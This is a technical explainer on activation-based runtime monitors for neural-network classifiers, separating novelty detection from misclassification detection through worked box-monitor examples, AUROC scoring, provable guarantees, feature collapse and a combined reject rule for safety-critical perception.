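# Novelty detection and misclassification detection in activation-based monitors of neural networks

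## What an activation monitor checks, and the two things a flag might mean

A neural-network classifier assigns every input, such as a camera image, to one class from a fixed list, even if none of them fits. A network whose list consists of cars, trucks and pedestrians will give a picture of a dog one of those labels, often with a high confidence score. In a car or an aircraft, where other software brakes or steers based on the label, engineers would like a warning during operation when a label should not be trusted.

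An activation monitor is one attempt to supply that warning. It is a separate component that reads the network's internal values while the network processes an input, and checks whether they fall within the region of values recorded from the training data. If they do, the monitor accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it raises a flag.

An activation monitor raises a flag when a network's internal values are unusual. A flag does not by itself mean that the network is probably wrong, because unusual values can accompany a correct answer. The network can also make a mistake while its internal values are ordinary, in which case the monitor raises no flag. What a safety engineer may conclude from a flag, or from the absence of one, depends on how often these two cases occur.

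### From training data to a recorded region

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, explain their monitor on a network small enough to work through by hand. Each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and the network sorts the pairs into two classes, A and B. The pair goes to two neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result by zero (engineers call this zeroing step a ReLU). The values in the example fit these formulas:

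$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 0.8x_2 - 0.2x_1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 0.3x_1 + 0.6x_2)$$

The two neurons form a hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the output, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are its activations. For the input $(0.8, 0.1)$, the first sum is negative, so $h_1 = 0$, while $h_2 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30$. The output layer turns these activations into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Image classifiers work the same way with many more neurons and layers. Monitors usually check a layer close to the output, on the assumption that activations there are similar within a class and differ between classes.

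To build the monitor, the engineer runs the training data through the trained network. Whenever the network classifies an input correctly, the engineer stores the hidden-layer activations for that input under its class. In the example, class B has five training points, with activations $(0.02, 0.33)$, $(0.04, 0.30)$, $(0, 0.27)$, $(0, 0.30)$ and $(0, 0.39)$. A box monitor keeps only the smallest and largest value for each neuron, so the box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 for $h_1$ and from 0.27 to 0.39 for $h_2$. The box for A, from four training points, runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for $h_1$ and from 0.45 to 0.51 for $h_2$.

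At runtime, the monitor looks up the box for the class that the network predicts and checks whether the input's activations lie inside it. The new input $(0.8, 0.2)$ produces activations $(0, 0.36)$, so the monitor accepts it if the network predicts B. The input $(0.3, 0.3)$ produces $(0.18, 0.27)$, which lies in neither box, so the monitor flags it whichever class the network predicts. However, the monitor compares only activations, and the layer may have discarded the information that made an input unusual. For example, $(2, -0.5)$ is far from all nine training points but produces the same activations, $(0, 0.30)$, as the training point $(0.8, 0.1)$, so no monitor on this layer can distinguish the two inputs.

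On real data, a single box per class tends to be too loose because the activations of one class form separate clusters with empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore draw one box per cluster, and the monitor accepts an input if its activations fall in any box of the predicted class. A box over $d$ neurons takes $2d$ numbers to store, however large the training set. When the monitor covers several layers, it accepts an input only if the activations pass the test at every layer.

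*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an older design that records only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. In the small example, every training point of class A gives the pattern 11, and those of class B give 11 or 01. The odd input $(0.3, 0.3)$ also gives 11, so an on/off monitor accepts what the box monitor flags. In a wide layer, an on/off monitor may instead flag too much, because 40 neurons allow about a trillion patterns and a harmless new image can easily produce one that no training image did. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns within a Hamming distance $\gamma$ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two patterns differ, and the engineer sets $\gamma$. If the only stored pattern is 001 and $\gamma = 1$, the recorded region, which they call the "comfort zone", grows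 to include 101, 011 and 000. Their storage method can handle roughly 200 neurons, so on larger layers they monitor only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

Both designs record only correctly classified training inputs. To decide whether to record the misclassified ones too, the builder must choose between two purposes for the monitor. A monitor meant to recognise data like the training data should include them. If the aim is to catch mistakes, they should be left out, because recording them would make the monitor accept activations that went with a wrong answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, report that their image network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, those images often appeared as outliers, and one outlier can make a box much larger. Leaving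 them out modestly increased the share of errors that a box monitor caught.

### Novelty and error

Write $f(x)$ for the network's prediction on input $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ for the true label. Guérin and colleagues define the two purposes as follows. Let $D_{ID}$ be the set of inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. An input is novel if it lies outside that set, and a perfect novelty monitor flags exactly the novel inputs. The model scope is the set on which the network is right,

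$$D_f = \{x \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and a perfect error monitor flags exactly the inputs outside $D_f$. The usual names for the two tasks are out-of-distribution detection and out-of-model-scope detection.

The subscript $f$ matters because error depends on the particular network, whereas novelty depends only on the task and the training data. A network retrained from a different starting point will make somewhat different mistakes, so an unchanged input can leave the model scope.

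A flag from an activation monitor does not directly establish that the input is novel or that the network has misclassified it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods of this kind test whether an input leads to features far from those in training, which is a third question. Activations depend on both the input and how the network processes it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that an engineer who sees an anomaly in the activations cannot be sure whether it came from unfamiliar data or from the network processing familiar data incorrectly. They propose reserving the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for components that examine only the input data, and judging every activation monitor by whether it catches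 wrong predictions. This is a sensible rule for testing, but it does not help an engineer tell which of the two caused an individual flag.

The monitors' developers also mix the two meanings of a flag. Cheng and colleagues interpret a flag as a decision without support in the training data, but they choose $\gamma$ by enlarging the region until flags on a labelled validation set tend to coincide with misclassifications. Henzinger and colleagues aim to detect classes that the network never trained on, and they treat finding other mistakes as a separate task, "failure prediction". But when scoring the monitor, they count a flag as correct whenever the network's prediction is wrong, even when the input belongs to a class the network trained on.

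Two yes-or-no properties give four cases. Suppose a network trained on pictures taken on clear days labels road users as cars, trucks, buses, cyclists or pedestrians.

| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car on a clear day, labelled "car" | A cyclist on a clear day, labelled "pedestrian" |
| Novel input | A car in fog, labelled "car" | A dog crossing the road, labelled "pedestrian" |

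A perfect novelty monitor flags the bottom row, and a perfect error monitor flags the right-hand column. Both give the same result for the clear-day car and the dog. The cyclist is an in-distribution error, so the novelty monitor accepts it and the wrong label reaches the rest of the vehicle. With the car in fog, the network generalises beyond its training data, but the novelty monitor discards the correct prediction. Guérin and colleagues count the cyclist as a loss of safety and the foggy car as a loss of availability, meaning readiness to deliver correct service.

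The bottom row mixes two kinds of input. The dog is a novel-class input, one whose true class is not among the network's outputs. No network with those outputs can label it correctly, so $f(x) \neq \Omega(x)$ and a flag is right under either reading. The car in fog is a shifted input, one whose class is known and only its appearance has changed, so the network may well label it correctly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists snow, night and sensor noise among the causes of such shifts, along with more unusual ones such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures date from summer. If all the novel inputs in an experiment come from new classes, the network mislabels every one of them, so the monitor can never flag a novel input that the network got right. The monitor can still miss errors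 on familiar inputs.

Papers use these terms differently. Henzinger and colleagues, like Ferreira and colleagues, use "novelty" for new classes only. Li and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean a new class, while Ferreira and colleagues use it to mean a known class in an unusual form. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use "out of distribution" to include part of what others call error. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign falls outside the detector's intended operating conditions, and a rare European sign may appear in too few training images to be learnable. The network failed to learn a third sign because of how its developers configured the training. Hodge and colleagues classify all three as out-of-distribution. By the definitions above, the third is an in-distribution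 error if the training data contained the sign.

### Where the training distribution ends

Guérin and colleagues show that defining $D_{ID}$ as a set in the formula is little help in deciding which inputs belong to it. They took the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and raised the brightness in steps. Their network's accuracy was 0.937 on the original images (factor 1), 0.804 at factor 2, 0.552 at factor 3, and 0.379 at factor 4.

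The data don't determine the factor at which images stop belonging to the training distribution, so the tester has to choose it. If the tester counts the factor-2 images as novel, a perfect novelty monitor rejects all of them, including the 80.4% that the network labels correctly. If the tester counts them as familiar, the monitor accepts all of them, including the 19.6% that the network mislabels. The network also mislabels 6.3% of the original images, which everybody counts as familiar.

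Guérin and colleagues cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun which found that new inputs almost never lie between training examples when the data are as high-dimensional as images. Even ordinary test images fall outside the region that one can reach by averaging training images, so lying within that region is not a workable definition of a familiar input. Strictly, only the training data are indisputably familiar. Every published novelty score therefore depends on a convention in which researchers count held-out test images as in distribution and count some other collection, or a deliberately altered copy, as out of distribution.

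It would be less arbitrary to call a set of images novel when the network's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. With a level of 0.5, only factor 4 would qualify, and with 0.9, factors 2 to 4 would. But this rule applies to whole sets, so it cannot be used to decide whether to flag a single image. It also makes novelty depend on the network, which the original definition was meant to avoid.

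Error is easier to define, at least for a classifier with a labelled test set, because the prediction can be compared with the label. Even then, some cases are unclear. Guérin and colleagues wonder whether one of their most heavily brightened images is still a picture of a dog. If it isn't, the stored label can no longer be used to judge the prediction. For a network that outputs a number, such as a steering angle, someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure. These problems are narrower than drawing the boundary of a distribution, and they mostly arise at the extremes.

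### Scoring a monitor

The original box monitor outputs only yes or no, which makes it awkward to compare with methods that produce a score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces this output with a score, the number of a box's bounds that an input exceeds. If the predicted class has several boxes, the score is the lowest count among them. A score of zero means the activations fit inside at least one box. The engineer chooses the score at which the monitor raises a flag.

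Here are ten invented inputs for the road-user network, with a monitor that raises a flag at six or more exceeded bounds.

| Input | Kind | Prediction | Bounds exceeded | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, clear day | familiar | car (correct) | 0 | accepts |
| Truck, clear day | familiar | truck (correct) | 1 | accepts |
| Cyclist, clear day | familiar | pedestrian (wrong) | 2 | accepts |
| Pedestrian, clear day | familiar | pedestrian (correct) | 3 | accepts |
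| Bus, clear day | familiar | bus (correct) | 4 | accepts |
| Another car, clear day | familiar | car (correct) | 5 | accepts |
| Car in fog | shifted | car (correct) | 9 | flags |
| Dog on the road | novel class | pedestrian (wrong) | 12 | flags |
| Truck in snow | shifted | truck (correct) | 14 | flags |
| Overturned truck | shifted | bus (wrong) | 17 | flags |

The monitor flags all four novel inputs and no familiar ones, but it is less accurate at detecting errors. The network makes three wrong predictions and the monitor flags two of them, so its error recall, the share of wrong predictions that it flags, is 67%. Two of its four flags fall on wrong predictions, which gives a flag precision of 50%. One of the six predictions it accepts is wrong, so the accepted-error rate is 17%, compared with an error rate of 30% without a monitor. The monitor also rejects two correct predictions out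 of ten inputs, an availability cost of 20%.

All of these figures change with the threshold. At a threshold of two, the monitor also catches the cyclist but flags three more correct predictions. Researchers who want a single number that does not depend on the threshold use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of targets flagged against the share of non-targets flagged for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

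The tester chooses what counts as a target, and Ferreira and colleagues note that switching from novelty detection to error detection requires only relabelling the test inputs. With novel inputs as targets, the table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The novel input has the higher count in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. With errors as targets, the monitor and the counts are the same, but there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The wrong prediction has the higher count in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71.

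The make-up of the test set matters just as much. If we add ninety more clear-day pictures to the ten, all correctly labelled and all with a count of zero, the monitor still catches two of the three errors, and half its flags are still wasted. But the accepted-error rate drops from 17% to about 1%, and the AUROC for errors rises from 0.71 to 0.98.

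## What can be proved about a flag and about an acceptance

Adding ninety ordinary pictures to the test set changed the scores in the last example. Henzinger and colleagues give two statements about an activation monitor that need no test set, because they follow from how the engineer builds the monitor.

Their first proposition is that the monitor never flags an input the engineer used to build it. At runtime the same network produces the same activations and prediction for that input, and the box for the predicted class encloses every activation recorded for that class. The proposition doesn't cover training images that the network misclassified, because the engineer left them out when building the monitor. It also no longer holds once someone retrains the network, because the stored boxes come from the old activations.

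Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" for their on/off monitor, that any pattern it reports as unseen really is unseen. This is the contrapositive of the first proposition. If the monitor accepts every recorded pattern, a flagged pattern cannot be a recorded one. With a tolerance of $\gamma$, a flagged pattern must differ in more than $\gamma$ positions from every pattern recorded for the predicted class. The guarantee is exact and needs no assumption about operating conditions. But "unseen" means only that the pattern was not recorded for the predicted class. It may have occurred in training under another class, or on an image that the network got wrong. The guarantee also does not establish whether the present prediction is wrong.

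Cheng and colleagues argue that such a guarantee makes a monitor easier to certify, because probabilistic claims are hard to certify when real traffic will probably deviate from any test set. That is fair, but a safety engineer most wants to know how likely a flagged prediction is to be wrong, and any answer to that is a probabilistic claim. They estimate this likelihood from validation images and note in a footnote that the estimate holds only if there is no shift between validation and operation.

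The second proposition connects flags with errors under the strong assumption that the recorded region has converged. Henzinger and colleagues call a region converged if recording any further correctly classified input of a known class would not enlarge it. A monitor with a converged region accepts every correct prediction, so a flag implies that the input does not belong to the predicted class.

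To see why, suppose that the network correctly labels an input B and the monitor flags it. The input's activations must then lie outside the region for B. But the engineer could record this input, because it is a correctly classified input of a known class, and recording it would enlarge the region, which contradicts convergence. So with a converged region, every flag falls on an error and the availability cost is zero.

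Satisfying both propositions doesn't guarantee any error recall. A region that covers every possible activation has trivially converged, and its monitor satisfies both propositions but catches no errors because it never raises a flag. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside the region supports no conclusion about the input's class, although a point outside it certainly doesn't belong to the recorded set. They suggest running a different novelty detector in parallel to handle novel inputs that land inside the region.

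### Why convergence remains an assumption

The definition of convergence covers every input of a known class that the network would classify correctly, including inputs that nobody has collected. One such input outside the region refutes convergence, but no finite number of inputs inside it can confirm convergence, because the next one may fall outside. An engineer with an exact description of everything the camera could deliver might instead calculate the extreme activations. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that such a description is usually incomplete, and often only the collected data indicate where the system is meant to operate.

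Finite data can still limit how often a correct prediction triggers a flag. Take a single box over $d$ neurons, built from $n$ correctly classified images of one class, and let the next correctly classified image of that class come from the same source. It falls outside the box only if it sets a new minimum or maximum for some neuron. Each of the $n+1$ images is equally likely to hold a given record, so the newcomer breaks it with probability at most $1/(n+1)$. There are $2d$ records to break, which gives

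$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{correct}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

For 40 neurons and 6,000 images, the limit is 80/6,001, or about 1.3%. More data lowers it, but never to zero. The calculation requires images not used in training the network, because training may make the network's activations on its training images unusually regular.

The condition that often fails in practice is "from the same source". A car in fog that the network labels correctly is an input of a known class, so a fully converged region would have to contain its activations. A region built from clear-day pictures can at best have converged for clear-day pictures. The second proposition then becomes weaker: a flag implies that the prediction is wrong or that the input is not a clear-day picture. The engineer is back with the original ambiguity. (In their tests, Henzinger and colleagues imitated convergence by recording the test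 images as well, which nobody can do with inputs that have yet to arrive.)

### Three inputs and two boxes

The small network from the first section illustrates how much the two propositions leave undecided. The box for A is $[0.30, 0.52] \times [0.45, 0.51]$ and the box for B is $[0, 0.04] \times [0.27, 0.39]$. With the output weights from Henzinger and colleagues' slides, the network predicts A when $h_1 > 0.6\,h_2$ and B otherwise. The true classes in this table are invented.

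| Input | Activations | Prediction | True class | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.36) | B | A | accepts |
| (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.30) | B | C, a novel class | accepts |
| (0.5, 0.7) | (0.46, 0.57) | A | A | flags |

The first input lies halfway between two training inputs of class B, (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2). If the classes overlap a little, an input of class A will occasionally appear there. The network then makes an in-distribution error, and the monitor accepts the input because nothing about it is unusual.

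The second input, taken from the first section, has the same activations as the training input (0.8, 0.1). Here it belongs to a class that the network has no label for. The monitor accepts inputs arbitrarily far away along the same line. For example, (200, −99.5) also gives the activations (0, 0.30).

The third input is an ordinary, correctly labelled A whose $h_2$ exceeds the recorded maximum of 0.51. The flag is a false alarm, and it proves that the region had not converged. If the engineer now records this input, the upper bound rises to 0.57, and this single point adds a strip of activations to the box. The monitor will then accept any later input that the network wrongly labels A and whose activations fall in that strip. As long as the engineer keeps the existing boxes, recording more inputs can only remove flags, whether false or justified, so the two accepted errors in the table would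 stay accepted however much data the engineer added.

### The limit on acceptance

The second row of the table is an instance of a limit that applies to every monitor of this kind, whatever the shape of its region. Write $\varphi(x)$ for the values at the watched layer and $g$ for the rest of the network, so that $f(x) = g(\varphi(x))$. The monitor reads only $\varphi(x)$ and the predicted label. Suppose that two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have different true classes, $\Omega(x) \neq \Omega(x')$, but identical values at the watched layer. Then

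$$f(x) = g(\varphi(x)) = g(\varphi(x')) = f(x').$$

One label cannot match two different true classes, so at least one of the predictions is wrong. The monitor receives identical information about both inputs, so it must accept both or flag both. Accepting both means accepting an error, while flagging both means rejecting a correct answer if one of the predictions was right. A better threshold, more training data or training on labelled errors cannot remove this limit. For the pair (2, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.1), a box monitor accepts the error. By the first proposition, it must accept the recorded training input, so it also accepts the novel one.

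Practical monitors treat many more inputs alike than this argument requires. A box monitor gives the same answer for all activations inside a box, and an on/off monitor gives the same answer for all activations with the same on/off pattern.

It is possible to prove that the network's output for every accepted input has a certain property, but not that the output matches the true class. In the method Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe, an engineer first proves that no activations inside the box can lead to an output from a specified unsafe set, such as a steering angle beyond some limit. The monitor then checks during operation that the activations stay inside the box. This proof is much easier than one for the whole network because it leaves out the image and all the layers before the box. In the small network, the proof works for B because $h_1$ is at most 0.04 and $0.6\,h_2$ is at least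 0.162 everywhere in B's box, so the output is always B. It fails for A because the network outputs B by a small margin at the corner (0.30, 0.51) of A's box. The first two inputs in the table fall inside B's box, so the proof covers them, but B is the wrong class for both.

Some different inputs must produce identical activations in a narrow layer. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and the last hidden layer of the digit network that Henzinger and colleagues tested has 40 neurons. A continuous function from more dimensions to fewer always maps some different points to the same point, but those points need not be recognisable pictures, let alone pictures of different things.

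In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed pairs of images that look different but have identical class scores. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final list of numbers is as long as the input, but only 1,000 of them, the class scores, decide the label. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, and calculated which image would produce that combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as the widely used ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. A search produced approximately the same effect in ResNet-152, an ordinary network.

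These images were deliberately constructed, and the match is at the class scores, which come after the layer that a monitor usually uses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary inputs have matching activations at a hidden layer.

### Feature collapse

Near-coincidences also arise without an attacker. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) say "feature collapse" occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. Their example has two clusters of points in a plane, one per class, surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a marked point from an empty area landed on top of one class.

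Ordinary training does little to keep a network's activations for novel inputs apart from those for familiar ones, because it rewards only distinctions between the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two overlapped heavily. A detector that measures distance to the familiar activations reached an AUROC of 0.537 for the dogs, barely better than chance.

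Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the problem lies in the activations. They trained a classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images, which gave it information that no real monitor has, and tested it on further images of both kinds. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible". The shortfall was still over 5% for the largest network they tried, on novel classes chosen to resemble ImageNet. I think "irreducible" is too strong a word for any such measurement. Their classifier was linear, and a more flexible one might separate some of the remaining images.

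Even when novel and familiar inputs produce different activations, the difference can be hard to use. Li and colleagues found that a distance-based detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average when they kept only the directions that best separated the novel images from the familiar ones. However, they needed the novel images to find those directions, and directions that improved detection on one collection of images made it worse on others.

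One remedy is to train the network differently, so that distances between activations stay in proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert, \qquad L_1 > 0.$$

Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz. The left-hand inequality rules out identical activations for different inputs. A layer with fewer dimensions than the input cannot satisfy it everywhere, so in practice designers only approximate it. van Amersfoort and colleagues did this by limiting how far each layer can stretch its input and by adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. They tested how well methods could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. One method that relies on distances between activations had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint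 and 0.959 with it. For another, the AUROC rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirms that the constraint reduces collapse and attributes most of the benefit to the residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not prevent collapse. The constraint also depends on which distance it preserves, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Measured pixel by pixel, a car in fog may be further from the same car in sunshine than a cyclist is from a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical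 Applications* (2024) instead requires the network to preserve distance in meaning, so that inputs with different meanings never share a representation. This is the right requirement, but nobody has a formula for distance in meaning, so the framework instead tests for collapse on chosen features.

### What watching earlier layers can repair

Two inputs that produce the same activations at one layer also do so at every later layer, but their activations may still differ at earlier layers. A monitor that also checks an earlier layer can therefore distinguish some inputs whose activations are identical at the last layer. In the small network, the only earlier layer is the input. The training inputs for B lie in the box $[0.6, 0.9] \times [0.1, 0.2]$. The novel input (2, −0.5) is far outside this box, so a monitor that checks both layers flags it.

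The other two rows of the table don't change. The in-distribution error (0.8, 0.2) also lies inside the input box for B, so the monitor still accepts it. The correct input (0.5, 0.7) lies inside the input box for A, but its hidden activations are still outside their box, so the monitor still flags it. Since the monitor accepts an input only if every layer passes, monitoring an additional layer can add flags but never remove them.

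Early layers also hold much detail unrelated to the class. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested novelty detection at each layer of seven kinds of image network, using confidence scores instead of boxes. Most networks did best at or near the final layer, and early layers were weak on their own. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped most, and adding more layers sometimes made detection worse.

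One version of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, was tested with a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images. Using the selected layers instead of the final layer alone reduced the share of novel images that also passed from 42% to 31%, averaged over four collections, but raised it from 37% to 46% on one of them, a set of scene photographs. The best combination of layers also differed between familiar datasets.

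*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar difficulty with single layers. Using the novel images to choose the best hidden layer improved detection considerably, but the best layer depended on the kind of shift. In some of the layers that separated novel from familiar images well, the novel images scored as more familiar than the familiar ones. An engineer who doesn't yet know what the novel inputs will be therefore has no sure way to pick the layer, or to know whether a high or a low score should count as a warning.

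## Why the best score for novelty is not the best score for errors

Even with an ideal choice of layer, a perfect novelty monitor would accept every error the network makes on in-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a monitor using the known "familiar" and "novel" labels of their test data, and in most cases it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. A better novelty score cannot catch these errors, because novelty is only one of two things that make a prediction likely to be wrong. Decision theory provides a way to weigh the two against each other.

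### Chow's reject rule

Take familiar inputs first. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a familiar input with the appearance $x$ belongs to class $y$. Accepting a wrong prediction costs 1, accepting a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting a prediction costs $c$ either way. If the network predicts the most probable class, the expected cost of accepting is the probability that this class is wrong, $u(x) = 1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

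$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c.$$

Chow published this rule in 1970. The cost $c$ is the highest probability of error the engineer will accept, so with $c = 0.2$ the monitor accepts any prediction that is at least 80% likely to be correct. The monitor does not need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and $c = 0.2$, where a probability of 0.88 for one class leads to the same decision as 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

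Nobody knows $P(y \mid x)$ for real images, but classifiers estimate it. Most networks end with a softmax, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and training pushes these numbers towards the true class probabilities. The largest, called the softmax confidence, estimates $\max_y P(y \mid x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed it as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples. Most later researchers worked on one of the two tasks and tested their methods only on that one.

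### Adding inputs from new classes

Now let a share $\pi$ of the inputs come from classes for which the network has no label. Write $p_O(x)$ for the density of these novel inputs at $x$, $p_I(x)$ for the density of familiar inputs, and

$$r(x) = \frac{\pi\, p_O(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p_I(x)}$$

for the odds that an input at $x$ is novel. If $r = 5$, the odds are five to one and the probability of novelty is 5/6. In general the input is novel with probability $r/(1+r)$ and familiar with probability $1/(1+r)$.

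Let $c_n$ be the cost of accepting a prediction on a novel input. The expected cost of accepting is then $(u + c_n r)/(1+r)$, while rejecting still costs $c$. Multiplying both by $1+r$ and moving the term $cr$ to the left gives the combined rule, which is to reject when

$$\bigl(1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)\bigr) + (c_n - c)\, r(x) > c.$$

If there are no novel inputs, $r = 0$ and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the network never made a mistake on familiar inputs, the first term would be zero and the monitor could use the odds of novelty alone, with a threshold of $c/(c_n - c)$, which is 0.25 for $c = 0.2$ and $c_n = 1$. The table applies all three rules to invented inputs with these costs.

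| Input | $u$ | $r$ | $u + 0.8r$ | Chow's rule ($u > 0.2$) | Novelty alone ($r > 0.25$) | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist or pedestrian, hard to tell | 0.45 | near 0 | 0.45 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Dog, confidently labelled "pedestrian" | 0.02 | 5 | 4.02 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Blurred figure, perhaps on a scooter | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.24 | accepts | accepts | rejects |

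Accepting the first input has an expected loss of 0.45 and accepting the dog has an expected loss of 0.84, while rejecting either has a loss of only 0.2. A monitor that uses only one score wrongly accepts one of these two inputs. Running both single-score monitors and rejecting whenever either one rejects does not reproduce the combined rule, because both accept the blurred figure, which the combined rule rejects. Its total probability of error is 23%, made up of two smaller risks that would each be tolerable alone.

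With $c_n = 1$, accepting a novel input counts the same as any other error, and the combined rule is Chow's rule with the overall probability of error in place of $u$. So even an engineer who cares only about errors needs the novelty term. The softmax confidence leaves it out, however well the network has been trained. Suppose that 90% of the inputs with a certain appearance are dogs, 9% are pedestrians and 1% are cyclists. The training data contained no dogs, so 90% of the familiar inputs with this appearance are pedestrians. On inputs with this appearance, a perfectly trained network predicts "pedestrian" with 90% confidence and is wrong 91% of the time. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) describe this effect in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, and prove that for any fixed confidence threshold there are problems on which it gives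 a different decision from the optimal one.

The combined rule matches the published theory. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, allow different penalties for rejecting familiar and novel inputs. Setting both penalties to $c$ in their first theorem gives the rule above. Narasimhan and colleagues assign no penalty to rejecting a novel input, which changes the weight on the odds from $c_n - c$ to $c_n$ but leaves the rule's form unchanged. Engineers often find it hard to assign penalties to errors, so Franc and colleagues also consider requirements such as "accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones". The best monitor again adds a multiple of the density ratio to the label uncertainty, and the requirements determine the multiple.

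All of this assumes that the network is always wrong on a novel input. For shifted inputs, such as a car in fog, the probability that the network mislabels them replaces $c_n$, and the weight on the odds becomes that probability minus $c$, which may be zero or negative. For the brightened photographs from the first section and $c = 0.2$, the average weight is −0.004 at factor 2, so a monitor gains nothing by rejecting images for being that bright. At factor 4 the weight is 0.421, which makes brightness a good reason to reject an image.

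### Which term an activation monitor estimates

A box or on/off monitor estimates the novelty term. Outside the recorded region, familiar activations are rare, so $p_I$ is small and $r$ is large. The estimate is rough because the engineer has no information about $p_O$ and in effect treats novel inputs as equally likely everywhere outside the region. Counting how many bounds an input exceeds gives a finer estimate of the same term.

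The monitor captures very little label uncertainty, even though the engineer records only correctly classified inputs. Where the network predicts the most probable class, the density of correctly classified familiar inputs is $p_I \times (1 - u)$. For the ambiguous cyclist, $u = 0.45$, so 55% of the familiar inputs with such activations are correctly classified, and the engineer needs to record only one of them for the box to cover the spot. Leaving out the misclassified inputs changes the region only where the network is nearly always wrong or where training inputs are scarce. A monitor trained on labelled errors, by contrast, can estimate $u$ directly.

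### Improving one score at the expense of the other

The ten road users from the first section show how the two aims conflict. The mislabelled cyclist exceeded only two of the monitor's bounds. Suppose a developer changes the monitor so that the cyclist exceeds 20 and the other nine counts stay the same. The AUROC for errors rises from 0.71 to 0.95. But the cyclist is a familiar input that now scores higher than all four novel ones, so the AUROC for novelty falls from 1 to 0.83, and a developer who tests only for novelty would undo the change.

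In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) found the same conflict on real photographs. They trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as novel inputs. They compared softmax confidence with the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class scores. Energy separated novel from familiar images better because it brought the scores of misclassified familiar images closer to those of correctly classified ones. It did not separate novel images any further from the correctly classified ones. Energy was therefore the worse score for a monitor that should reject both errors and novel inputs.

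One explanation is that training makes the softmax outputs approximate $P(y \mid x)$, so they carry the best available information about errors on familiar inputs. Novelty detectors tend to improve by using other signals, such as unnormalised class scores or hidden activations, and so lose part of that information.

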